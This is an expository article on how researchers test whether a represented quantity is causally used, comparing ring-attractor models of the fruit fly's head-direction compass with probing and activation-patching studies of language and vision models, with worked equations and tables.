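# How to show that a representation is causally used: ring attractors in the brain and interpretability of AI models

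## What it means to say that a brain or a model uses a representation

In neuroscience and in research on AI models, a representation is an internal state that varies with some quantity, such as the direction an animal faces or the day of the week a sentence mentions. Researchers find these states by recording the activity of neurons or the numbers inside a model, then fitting a function that recovers the quantity from the recordings. The fit can succeed even if the animal or model does not use the state. To find out whether it does, researchers need other experiments, and some of the most thorough are on the sense of direction, especially in fruit flies.

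### Heading in a fly, weekdays in a language model

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when the animal's head points in one direction. James Ranck reported the first ones in rats in 1984, and researchers have since found them in mice, monkeys and bats. Different cells prefer different directions, so together they cover the full circle. They keep working in the dark, although their alignment with the outside world slowly drifts.

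In the fruit fly, the equivalent cells form an actual ring. These E-PG neurons, or compass neurons, receive input in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain that is divided into 16 wedges. A single patch of raised activity, called the bump, moves around this ring as the fly turns. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman first recorded it in 2015, in flies walking on a floating ball with their heads fixed under a microscope. The review *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* puts the bump's width at five or six wedges. A second population, the P-EN neurons, responds to turning. Each P-EN neuron sends its output to a part of the ring slightly to one side of the E-PG neurons that drive it. A turn excites the P-EN neurons on one side of the brain more than those on the other, which moves the bump around the ring.

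That account of the P-EN neurons comes from *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017). The researchers also estimated the fly's heading from activity in the ring. They drew an arrow outward through each of 16 sectors, made its length proportional to the activity there, and added the arrows up. The direction of the sum followed the fly's heading closely, with some drift, even in darkness. But they did this sum on a computer, from images of the whole ring, so the result doesn't show whether anything in the fly's brain does something equivalent.

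The same gap exists in language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a long vector of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors in sequence, and each layer's output vector is called an activation. The last layer's activation determines the probability of each possible next token.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. A model asked for the day three days after Friday might move three steps around this circle. Engels and colleagues intervened on the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that they use these circles for such calculations.

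Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They could recover the circle at the weekday's own position in the text across successive layers. But the model does the addition at a different position, the last token of the question, around layer 18. At that token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they found ordinary base-10 addition. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When they copied the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it answers month questions without intervention. So an observer can read the day from the circle, but the model apparently does not use the circle to do the addition.

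### Three claims and a circuit of three units

Decoding means recovering a quantity from internal activity. AI researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on activations. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to the internal state, the family of functions the observer may fit, and the error the observer will tolerate, so a nonlinear probe may be able to decode a quantity that a linear probe cannot. In an intervention, the experimenter instead changes an internal state and lets the rest of the system run.

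Someone who says that a system "represents" heading may be making any of three claims.

- The information is present: an observer can decode heading from the recorded units.
- The circuit maintains the value: the recorded units help to hold or update heading, and do not merely copy it from elsewhere.
- Later stages read the value out: changing it changes behaviour in the way the new value predicts.

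A very small circuit shows how these come apart. Suppose an animal has three neurons, A, B and C, and must turn toward a lamp. The lamp is on the right (x = +1) or on the left (x = −1) and normally stays on. All three units start at zero, and at each time step they update as follows, with sign(0) = 0:

A(t+1) = x

B(t+1) = sign(2B(t) + A(t))

C(t+1) = B(t)

The animal turns right when A is +1 and left when A is −1. After three steps every unit equals x, and an observer can decode the lamp's side from any of them without error.

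Suppose an experimenter flips one unit to the wrong sign for a single step. If the unit is C, it returns to the correct value at the next step, because it only copies B, and the animal's turning never changes. Of the three claims, only the first is true of C. If the unit is B, it stays wrong for the rest of the trial, because its connection to itself outweighs the input from A. B also keeps its value if the lamp goes out. So B maintains the value, but the animal still turns toward the lamp when B is wrong, because its turning depends only on A. Flipping A sends the animal the wrong way for one step, until the lamp resets A, so behaviour can depend on a unit that doesn't maintain the value.

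Finally, suppose we rewire the animal so that its turning follows B. Once the units have settled, recordings from undisturbed trials look exactly as they did before, so passive recording can't distinguish the rewired animal from the original. But flipping B now sends the animal the wrong way until the trial ends, and all three claims are true of B.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves a general version of the point. It describes a classifier whose output depends only on a quantity Z, while an observer can decode another quantity, M, from its internal representation. Then

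P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂))

for any two values of M, where "do" marks a value that an experimenter has set rather than merely observed. This intervention acts on the quantity in the world. Most of the experiments on compasses and language models go further in and change the internal state itself.

Recovery in the flip test doesn't prove that a unit is a copy. C recovered because it was a copy, but a unit can also recover because a partner holds the same value and restores it. In a 2016 study, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced a region of the mouse cortex that holds a planned movement during a delay. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026)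 take this to mean that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one repair the other. From the one-sided experiment alone, a researcher could have mistaken each hemisphere for a copy.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The three claims need different kinds of evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about AI models with a three-rung ladder that Judea Pearl devised for causal inference. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

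The lowest rung is association. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the activations cause the refusal, because an earlier layer might represent some other concept that causes both. The second rung is intervention. The researcher sets the activations to a chosen value and checks whether the refusal rate changes. A change shows that intervening at this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's training). The third rung is a counterfactual about a single case. Given one jailbreak that worked, the researcher asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse.

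Association is enough to show that information is present, but it can mislead badly about stronger claims. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that in one language model, which had to infer how expert its conversation partner was, the partner's expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8. Changing the encoded expertise at that layer had no effect on the output, and changes began to affect the output only near layer 36.

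To show that a circuit maintains a value, researchers must intervene on the units they recorded and then keep recording to see whether the new value stays.

Showing that later stages read the value out also requires an intervention, and behaviour has to change in the way the new value predicts. Suppose a fly is holding a straight course and an experimenter shifts its bump to where it would sit if the fly had veered 90° to the right. If the fly steers by the bump, it should turn left by about 90°. If it stumbles or stops, the experiment has shown only that the neurons matter for walking, as do many neurons unrelated to heading. Predicting the turn requires some idea of what the later stages do with the heading. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* proposes that the fly's brain compares the E-PG heading with a goal direction provided by another group of neurons,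 the FC2 cells.

The prediction about the fly is in effect a counterfactual claim about what this fly would have done at this moment had the bump been somewhere else. Biologists can't rerun that moment, so they rely on many similar trials. With a language model, a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still place most such experiments on the second rung, because the results describe an average effect over a set of prompts, and a counterfactual claim must also specify what the experimenter held fixed. They add that a component can be sufficient to change the output without being necessary for it, since other pathways may have the same effect.

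Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is merely represented from information that is "computationally implicated", meaning that downstream computations use it. They also distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs.

They illustrate the second distinction with birdsong. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers after a while. The sudden loss also disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate deficit exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, and the amount of this self-repair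 varies from input to input. In both systems, the measured effect combines the missing part's contribution with the rest of the system's reaction. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then deriving where and when an intervention should have an effect and which downstream quantities should stay the same.

### Disagreement over the word

Some of the disagreement about representations is about what the word means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it, and groups the uses into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the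 object in view, but extracting it takes a lot more processing. At Level 3, the state must make a difference downstream. Researchers have shown this for a motion-sensitive area of the monkey's brain by intervening there and changing the monkey's judgment of which way a field of dots was moving.

Baker and colleagues do not treat Level 3 as the best level. It excludes, for example, a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will understand only later.

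Levels 1 and 2 both fall under the claim that information is present, but Level 2 puts tighter limits on the decoder or on which information counts. Level 3 corresponds to reading out. None of the levels corresponds to maintaining a value, and this omission matters for the compass because much of the research on it is about maintenance. The review comes closest in its remark on working memory, where sustained activity can count as used by the memory system even if no behaviour follows.

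In their review, Baker and colleagues accept either a subsystem or the whole animal as the user of a representation, depending on the task. In the lamp-following animal, C responds to B, so B has a user inside the circuit even though B has no effect on the animal's legs before the rewiring. A complete claim of use therefore includes both what uses the state and what it is used for.

Even a clear causal role may not settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether the region represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

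In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at their conference poster in 2024, some visitors said that they thought about representations at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse. But in a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, 53.5% used language that could be read as stronger than the method supports. In 12.4% of the claims the gap was two rungs, typically because a probing result was described as showing that the model "encodes" something.

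These figures depend heavily on how the claims were coded. A language model did the main annotation, and when seven language models repeated it, their agreement was only moderate. "Encodes" and "represents" counted as third-rung claims, though many authors use them to mean only "is decodable from". Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say that their study measures wording and does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

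The evidence about the fly's compass starts with recordings, which show what can be decoded from the neurons' activity. Theorists have modelled the compass as a ring attractor, a recurrent network whose stable states form a closed loop with one state for each direction, and experimenters have tested the model's predictions about how the bump of activity persists, drifts and recovers. Others have moved the bump directly, silenced the neurons, or traced the wiring between them. Most of these methods have counterparts in AI research, where researchers train probes, overwrite activations, remove components and read the weights. But the fly's ring sustains its activity from one moment to the next, while a language model passes each token's vector up through its layers once. A positive result in an AI model may therefore not support the same claim that it supports in the fly, and this has to be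 checked for each test.

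## Decoding: what recordings and probes can show

### Recording a sense of direction

Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, gave the first detailed description of head-direction cells. They put rats in a grey cylinder 76 cm across, with a white card on the wall as the only deliberate landmark, and threw in food pellets to keep them moving over the whole floor. Each rat wore a red and a green light on its head, and a computer used the lights to calculate the head's direction 60 times a second. Meanwhile, thin wires recorded the firing of single neurons in the postsubiculum, a region close to the hippocampus.

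Of the 239 neurons recorded in 16 rats, 61 were head-direction cells, and 24 of these were analysed in detail. A typical cell was nearly silent until the head came within about 40° of its preferred direction. Its firing rate then rose linearly to a peak and fell linearly on the far side. The rat's location in the cylinder made little difference, and neither did whether it was eating, running or sitting still. One cell hardly changed over 23 days.

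A single head direction cell can't specify a heading. If it fires at half its peak rate, the head is about 20° to one side or the other of the cell's preferred direction, and a second cell with a different preference is needed to tell which. Taube and colleagues found no tendency for neighbouring cells to prefer similar directions, so the rat's cells aren't physically arranged in a ring, although later recordings in mice showed that the joint activity of such cells traces out a ring.

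In the fly, the neurons do lie in a ring, and Seelig and Jayaraman recorded the whole ring at once in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*. Their flies' E-PG neurons contained a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. A curved screen displayed a bright vertical stripe, and when the fly turned on its ball, the stripe moved as a fixed landmark would appear to move. In 15 flies, a single bump of activity about 82° wide travelled around the ring with the stripe.

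A single bump in response to one stripe could mean that the neurons were simply mapping what the fly saw. Seelig and Jayaraman therefore showed the fly several vertical and horizontal stripes, which should have produced a wider and more complicated pattern if the ring were a map of the scene. They again found a single bump, about 85° wide.

The fly's turning moved the stripe and might also have moved the bump directly. To separate the effects of the stripe and the turning, the researchers made the stripe jump by 60° or 120° while the fly walked. Across 50 jumps in six flies, the bump generally moved to match, though sometimes slowly. They also changed how far the stripe moved for a given turn, and the bump nearly always followed the stripe rather than the turning. In darkness, the bump followed the turning, with an error that often grew over time.

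### The population vector average

To turn these images into a heading, Seelig and Jayaraman used the population vector average, the same sum of arrows that Turner-Evans and colleagues used later. If neuron i sits at angle θᵢ on the ring and has activity aᵢ, the calculation is:

x = Σ aᵢ cos θᵢ

y = Σ aᵢ sin θᵢ

decoded angle = the direction of the arrow (x, y)

Here it is for six neurons spaced 60° apart.

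| Angle on the ring | Activity | Contribution to x | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 4 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| 120° | 1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 180°, 240°, 300° | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 7 | 3.50 | 4.33 |

The arrow (3.50, 4.33) points to 51°. The most active neuron is at 60°, but its neighbour at 0° is more active than its neighbour at 120°, which shifts the estimate towards 0°. Dividing the arrow's length, 5.57, by the total activity gives a strength of 0.80, where 1 would mean that all the activity was at one angle. Adding one unit of activity to every neuron would leave the direction at 51°, because six equal arrows evenly spaced around a circle cancel, but the strength would fall to 0.43.

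The bump's angle on the ring has to be corrected before it can be read as a heading, because its offset from the stripe differs between flies and sometimes between trials in the same fly. Seelig and Jayaraman corrected for this by subtracting the median difference between the arrow and the stripe's true position. If that difference were 60° in some trial, an arrow at 51° would mean a heading of −9°. The experimenter can't calculate this correction from the neural recording alone, because it also depends on the stripe's position.

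The population vector average otherwise has nothing to fit, because the angles come from the anatomy. It is therefore unlikely to succeed by fitting an accidental pattern in the data, as decoders with thousands of adjustable weights can. In a further group of flies, the correlation between the arrow's total rotation and the fly's averaged 0.79 to 0.85 with a stripe in view, and 0.60 in darkness before the flies had seen the stripe.

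### Copies, correlates and traces

Neurons that only copied the ring's activity would give the same arrow, even if they drove nothing else, as with unit C in the lamp-following animal.

Decoding can also succeed on activity that merely accompanies a behaviour. Flies tend to walk toward a stripe, and the bump tracks the stripe while they do, but they can keep the stripe in front of them even when experimenters silence the compass neurons.

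Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, give an example from human vision. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, or voxels. From these measurements, researchers can decode the direction of a moving pattern better from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than from a later area, MT+. But most neurons in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. The difference in decoding probably comes from a direction-dependent bias in the responses of early visual areas, which MT+ lacks and which has little to do with how neurons encode motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that V1 is more specialised for motion than MT+.

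Ritchie and colleagues reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that successful decoding is strong evidence about what a pattern of activity represents. They object that researchers rarely know which information the decoder is using.

The decoder's weights don't solve this problem. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe two voxels that share the same noise. In the simplest version, they respond as follows:

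voxel 1 = signal + noise

voxel 2 = noise

The best linear decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, which removes the noise they share and leaves only the signal. Voxel 2 therefore gets as large a weight as voxel 1, although on its own it carries no information about the stimulus.

### Which causal conclusions the data allow

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what researchers can conclude about causes from this kind of analysis. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity. Let C be the condition and X one measured feature of the activity, such as the response of one voxel. Then X is relevant to encoding if

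P(X | C) ≠ P(X)

and relevant to decoding if

P(C | all features) ≠ P(C | all features except X).

A feature is relevant to encoding if it varies with the condition, and relevant to decoding if it adds information that the other features lack. Voxel 2 is relevant only to decoding.

The conclusions also depend on whether the decoded variable comes before or after the brain activity. An experimenter can randomly set a stimulus, which comes before the activity, but can't set a response, such as a movement, which comes after it.

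| Relevant to encoding | Relevant to decoding | If C is a stimulus, X is | If C is a response, X is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | an effect of it | possibly a cause (inconclusive) |
| No | Not tested | not an effect | not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Not tested | No | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | an effect | possibly a cause (inconclusive) |
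| Yes | No | an indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | not an effect, but useful context | not a cause, but useful context |
| No | No | neither | neither |

"Context" describes features like voxel 2, which help an observer interpret the others. Two examples explain most of the table. If a stimulus drives X₁ and X₁ drives X₂, then X₂ is an effect of the stimulus but adds nothing to decoding once X₁ is known, so a decoding model alone would miss X₂. If X₁ causes a movement and also drives X₂, then X₂ predicts the movement without influencing it, as unit C did.

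An unmeasured cause of both the activity and the movement could have the same effect, so no result in the last column establishes a cause. The rules also assume that causal influences never cancel exactly and there is enough data to detect every statistical dependence. "Direct" and "indirect" are relative to the features the researchers measured.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to brain rhythms in 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that rhythms in some higher areas of the cortex, including the precuneus and anterior cingulate, responded to the instruction only indirectly, through other cortical activity.

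Seelig and Jayaraman controlled the jumping stripe they showed the fly, so they could conclude that the stripe affects the bump. The fly's next turn is a response, so even if the bump predicts it, the bump is only a possible cause.

### Relating decoded categories to people's decisions

In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) tried to narrow down which decodable information might guide behaviour. They used two sets of fMRI scans, each from 15 people looking at pictures of objects. For each voxel, they trained a linear classifier to tell, for example, animate objects from inanimate ones using the small cluster of voxels around it.

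Such a classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible activity patterns. If the brain uses a similar boundary to sort the pictures, those far from it should be easier, and people should sort them faster than those close to it. For each categorisation task, the researchers measured the reaction times of 50 other people online. They checked where in the brain a picture's distance from the boundary predicted how fast people sorted it.

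| Categories | Voxels where decoding succeeded | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set of scans | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate objects, none for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate objects, none for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | none |

For animate objects, the share of voxels that predicted speed rose along the ventral stream, the visual pathway along the underside of the brain. This suggests that later areas in the stream hold the category in a format closer to the one people use to make decisions.

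Grootswagers and colleagues say that the correlation does not imply a causal link. An unusual picture of an animal might produce an ambiguous pattern in a brain area and also slow people down, even if the decision doesn't use activity in that area. Because the reaction times came from different people than the scans, the study also can't relate the activity in one person's brain to that person's own decision. The zero correlations don't prove that information is unused, either. A study with fifteen noisy sets of scans can miss a real correlation, and the brain might sort humans from animals with a different boundary from the classifier's.

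### Probes and a model that counts

By 2021, researchers had found similar gaps in AI models between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses. According to Hu and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the model's behaviour. Training a model to produce good outputs doesn't necessarily remove information that those outputs don't need.

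Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions through the layers of ViT-B/32 and found mismatches in both directions. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer with 12 layers. It cuts an image into square patches and assigns a token to each, much as a language model does with pieces of text. An extra token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image, and the model's answer comes from it.

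Huang and Chang took a version that already recognised objects in photographs and trained it further to count black shapes, from 1 to 10. Each shape was either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. They made 100 images for each count and used three quarters of them for training. The model then counted correctly on every image, including those it had not trained on.

They then used interchange interventions, also known as activation patching, copying part of an activation from the model's run on one image into its run on another. In the basic experiment, the model answered 2 for an image containing a square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image containing only the same square.

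In the early layers, copying the rectangle's activation into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is much like drawing the rectangle into the image. In the middle layers, copying the square's activation also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in both images, and copying it in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. By this stage, the square's token evidently carried information about the rest of the image. In the final layers, copying the square's activation had no effect. Copying the CLS token's activation changed the answer only in these final layers.

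The probe results were almost the reverse of the causal results. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to recover the count from one object token, one background token and the CLS token of each image. In the middle layers, where the object tokens could change the answer, probes recovered the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, where the same tokens had no effect, accuracy rose above 90%. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, before copying that token had any effect on the answer.

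After the last layer, the object tokens cannot affect the answer, because it comes from CLS and no further layer can move information between tokens. But their influence disappeared earlier. In a test with four shapes, copying the rectangle had stopped working by layer 9 (the layers are numbered 0 to 11).

To explain the CLS result, Huang and Chang instead suggest that in the middle layers the model is still writing information from the object tokens into CLS, so later layers can override whatever an experimenter puts there. Unit C in the lamp-following animal recovered from a flip in a similar way. The failed intervention therefore shows that the CLS token's value at that stage doesn't determine the model's answer, though the model may still read it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* reports a similar gap between decoding and influence in a language model.

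It is less clear what information the middle-layer object tokens hold. Huang and Chang removed three squares from an image of four shapes, leaving only the rectangle, and copied activations back from the original run. Copying the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8. Copying one square's activation as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares brought it back to 4. If each token held an accurate total, copying the rectangle's activation alone might have restored the answer to 4. The tokens more likely hold partial or approximate information about the total.

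The probes' poor accuracy fits that reading, but it could have other causes. A linear probe for ten counts on this model's activations has 7,680 weights, not counting constant terms, and the training set had only 750 images. The count might also be encoded in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Still, the same kind of probe worked well on the CLS token. Huang and Chang checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images, using one model and one artificial task, and they call their account of how the count moves between tokens preliminary.

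### What decoding contributes

An intervention can show that a state affects the output without showing what information the state carries. The probe results count against the idea that the square's token stores the number of shapes, a conclusion a researcher might have drawn from the interchange experiments alone. Huang and Chang point out more generally that a causally active token may carry either reliable information about the task or some intermediate signal. In the fly, experimenters need decoding to plan an intervention, because they can't predict how far the fly will turn after they move its bump unless they already know which heading each bump position represents.

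Decoding also shows something about format. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that if a linear decoder succeeds, a single downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could recover the same quantity. How researchers test the decoder determines which quantity they can say it recovers. A decoder trained on responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog would probably work on new responses to those photographs even in the retina, because any two different images produce different patterns there. To show that a region distinguishes cats from dogs, researchers must test the decoder on animals that were not in its training data. Seelig and Jayaraman made a similar check for heading with a multi-stripe scene and trials in darkness.

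Errors in the bump's position can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a fly tries to walk at 0° in the dark, but its bump has drifted so that the decoded heading is 20° too high. If the fly steers by the bump, it will turn until the decoded heading is 0°, and will actually walk at −20°. Over many trials, its error in course should be equal and opposite to the decoded error. Trials with an accurate bump can't provide this test, because any other signal that follows the true heading would predict the same course. When Seelig and Jayaraman displayed two identical stripes, the bump occasionally switched from one to the other. These switches offered a possible natural test, since a fly steering by the bump should have changed course at that moment.

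The equivalent test in an AI model is to probe the cases it gets wrong. For example, a model might answer 6 when there are seven shapes. If the probe also decodes 6, the decoded state becomes a better candidate for the source of the answer. If the probe decodes 7, the model had the right count at that point and something else determined its output. Huang and Chang couldn't make this comparison because their model made no mistakes.

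Errors in the fly's bump and in its walking can match because they have a common cause. A faulty turning signal could shift the bump and, by a separate route, steer the fly off course by the same amount. To rule this out, an experimenter has to move the bump without changing the turning signal.

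## The ring attractor model and the predictions it makes

To predict what will happen after moving the fly's bump, an experimenter needs to know what holds it in place. In the ring attractor model, the connections between the neurons hold the bump in place, and they can do so at any position on the ring.

*A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) proposed such a network. In this model, head-direction cells with similar preferred directions excite one another and cells with very different ones inhibit one another, so the only stable state is a single cluster of active cells. *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex* (Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky, 1995) solved the equations of a closely related network for visual neurons, each of which responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle.

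The ring in these models is a pattern of connections, so the neurons needn't be arranged in a physical circle. The rat's head-direction cells aren't, and the locust's ellipsoid body is a crescent with two separate ends. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) simulated circuits based on fly and locust anatomy, and both worked as ring attractors.

### The equation

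Let r(θ) be the firing rate of the neuron that prefers direction θ, and suppose there is a neuron for every θ. The rates change as follows:

τ dr(θ)/dt = −r(θ) + [I + ∫ w(θ−θ′) r(θ′) dθ′/2π]₊

w(θ−θ′) = −J0 + J1 cos(θ−θ′)

The time constant τ sets how quickly a neuron responds. The term −r(θ) makes its firing rate decay when it has no input. The input I is steady and the same for every neuron, so it contains no information about heading. The integral averages the input from the rest of the ring, where w(θ−θ′) is the strength of the connection from the neuron at θ′ to the neuron at θ. The brackets [ ]₊ replace negative values with zero, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

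J0 sets the strength of the inhibition that every neuron exerts equally on every other. J1 adds excitation between neurons that prefer similar directions and further inhibition between those that prefer directions more than 90° apart. With J0 = 2 and J1 = 4, for example, the connection strength is +2 between neurons with the same preferred direction, 0 between those 60° apart and −6 between those 180° apart.

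The cosine makes the integral easy to evaluate. Let r0 be the average firing rate around the ring. Let ψ be the direction of the population vector, the sum of arrows from the previous section, and let r1 be its length divided by the number of neurons. The total input to the neuron at θ is then

I − J0 r0 + J1 r1 cos(θ−ψ).

Each neuron's input therefore depends on the others only through their average activity and their population vector. In *Traveling Waves and the Processing of Weakly Tuned Inputs* (1997), Ben-Yishai, Hansel and Sompolinsky write the equations in this form for a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In the model, the connections compute the sum that Turner-Evans and colleagues calculated on a computer, and the result determines how the neurons fire next.

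### The shape and size of the bump

When the rates have stopped changing, each neuron's rate equals its input, or zero if the input is negative. If we measure angles from the population vector, so that ψ = 0, the solution has the form

r(θ) = A[cos θ − cos θc]₊

where A = J1 r1 and A cos θc = J0 r0 − I. This is a bump centred on 0°, and neurons further than θc from its centre are silent.

The bump has to produce the population vector that sustains it. We can calculate that vector's length from the bump's shape:

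r1 = (A/2π) ∫ (cos θ − cos θc) cos θ dθ, from −θc to θc

r1 = (A/2π)(θc − ½ sin 2θc)

Since A = J1 r1, the height A cancels, which leaves a condition on the width alone, with θc in radians:

J1(θc − ½ sin 2θc) = 2π

If J1 = 4, the bracket must equal π/2. This holds when θc = π/2 (90°), because sin π = 0. Half of the ring is then active, and the bump is a simple cosine. It falls to half its height at 60° on either side of its peak, so its width at half height is 120°.

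The height depends on the inhibition and the steady input. The average rate is

r0 = (A/π)(sin θc − θc cos θc)

and for θc = 90° this is A/π. Since cos 90° = 0, J0 r0 must equal I. With J0 = 2 and I = 1, r0 is 0.5 and A is 0.5π, or about 1.57. As a check, the bracket of π/2 gives r1 = A/4 = 0.39, and J1 r1 is again 1.57.

Stronger J1 makes the bump narrower, and a narrower bump needs more inhibition to keep its activity from growing without limit. The minimum comes from requiring A to be positive.

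| J1 | Cutoff θc | Width at half height | J0 must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 120° | 0 |
| 8.2 | 65.5° | 90° | 3.0 |
| 10.5 | 59.4° | 82° | 4.8 |

Seelig and Jayaraman reported a width of about 82° in flies, while *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* gives five or six wedges, which is between 112° and 135°. The appropriate J1 therefore depends heavily on the measurement and its definition of width.

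If J1 is less than 2, no value of θc satisfies the condition. All the neurons then settle at the same firing rate, and a bump lasts only as long as input from outside the ring sustains it. Ben-Yishai and colleagues found the same threshold, which they wrote as J2 > 2/β, where β is how steeply a neuron's firing rate rises with its input (β = 1 in the equation above).

A researcher could easily mistake a network just below this threshold for an attractor. With J1 = 1.9, a weak cue produces a slight bump, which takes about 20τ to shrink to 37% of its height after the cue disappears. Activity in unconnected neurons would shrink that much in τ, while the bump in a ring attractor would keep its height indefinitely.

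### Why the bump can rest anywhere, and how turning moves it

The connection strengths depend only on the difference θ−θ′, and the input I is the same everywhere. Rotating the whole bump by 30° therefore rotates the input it generates by 30°, so the rotated bump is another solution. This is true for every angle, and the solutions form a closed loop. Such a curve or surface of states is called a manifold.

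The effect of a small disturbance depends on its direction in relation to this loop. A slight shift of the bump raises activity on one side and lowers it on the other, in proportion to sin θ. The connections feed this disturbance back, multiplied by

J1(θc − ½ sin 2θc)/2π

which the width condition has already fixed at exactly 1. The feedback balances the decay, and the shift stays. Changes to the bump's height or shape fade. With J1 = 4 and J0 = 2, even the slowest of them falls to 37% of its size within 1.8τ. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, give the same contrast as a general property of continuous attractors, the family of networks that includes the ring: the network recovers from a push off the manifold but retains a push along it.

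Suppose the bump is at 0° and an experimenter briefly excites neurons near 90°, raising the ring's average activity from 0.5 to 0.55. The population vector had a length of 0.39 toward 0°, and the excitation adds 0.05 toward 90°, so the vector now points to 7.3°. Because the recurrent input is symmetrical about the population vector, it can change the vector's length but not its direction. The model therefore predicts that within a few multiples of τ, the network will have a single bump of the original shape at 7.3°.

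The bump can follow the animal's turns only if the ring receives an input that is stronger on one side of the bump. Skaggs and colleagues proposed two sets of "rotation" cells, one for left turns and one for right. Each rotation cell receives input from the head-direction cell at its own position and from the vestibular system (the balance organs of the inner ear and their connections in the brain). It fires only when both inputs are active. Right-turn cells excite the head-direction cells just to the right, so during a right turn the bump moves right, activates a new set of rotation cells and moves again. The fly's P-EN neurons have this arrangement.

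In the equation, we can represent the turning signal by adding K sin(θ−θ′) to the connection strength, where K is positive for turns in one direction and negative for turns in the other. The recurrent input now peaks slightly ahead of the bump, at an angle whose tangent is K/J1. The neurons' activity moves toward that peak, but the peak moves too. The bump rotates steadily at a speed of

K/(J1 τ) radians per unit time.

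If J1 = 4 and K = 0.4, the bump moves 0.1 radians, or about 5.7°, in each interval τ. If K is proportional to the animal's turning speed, with the right constant of proportionality, the bump turns exactly as fast as the animal, and its position is the running total of the animal's turns. Kechen Zhang worked out a theory of this kind for head-direction cells in 1996.

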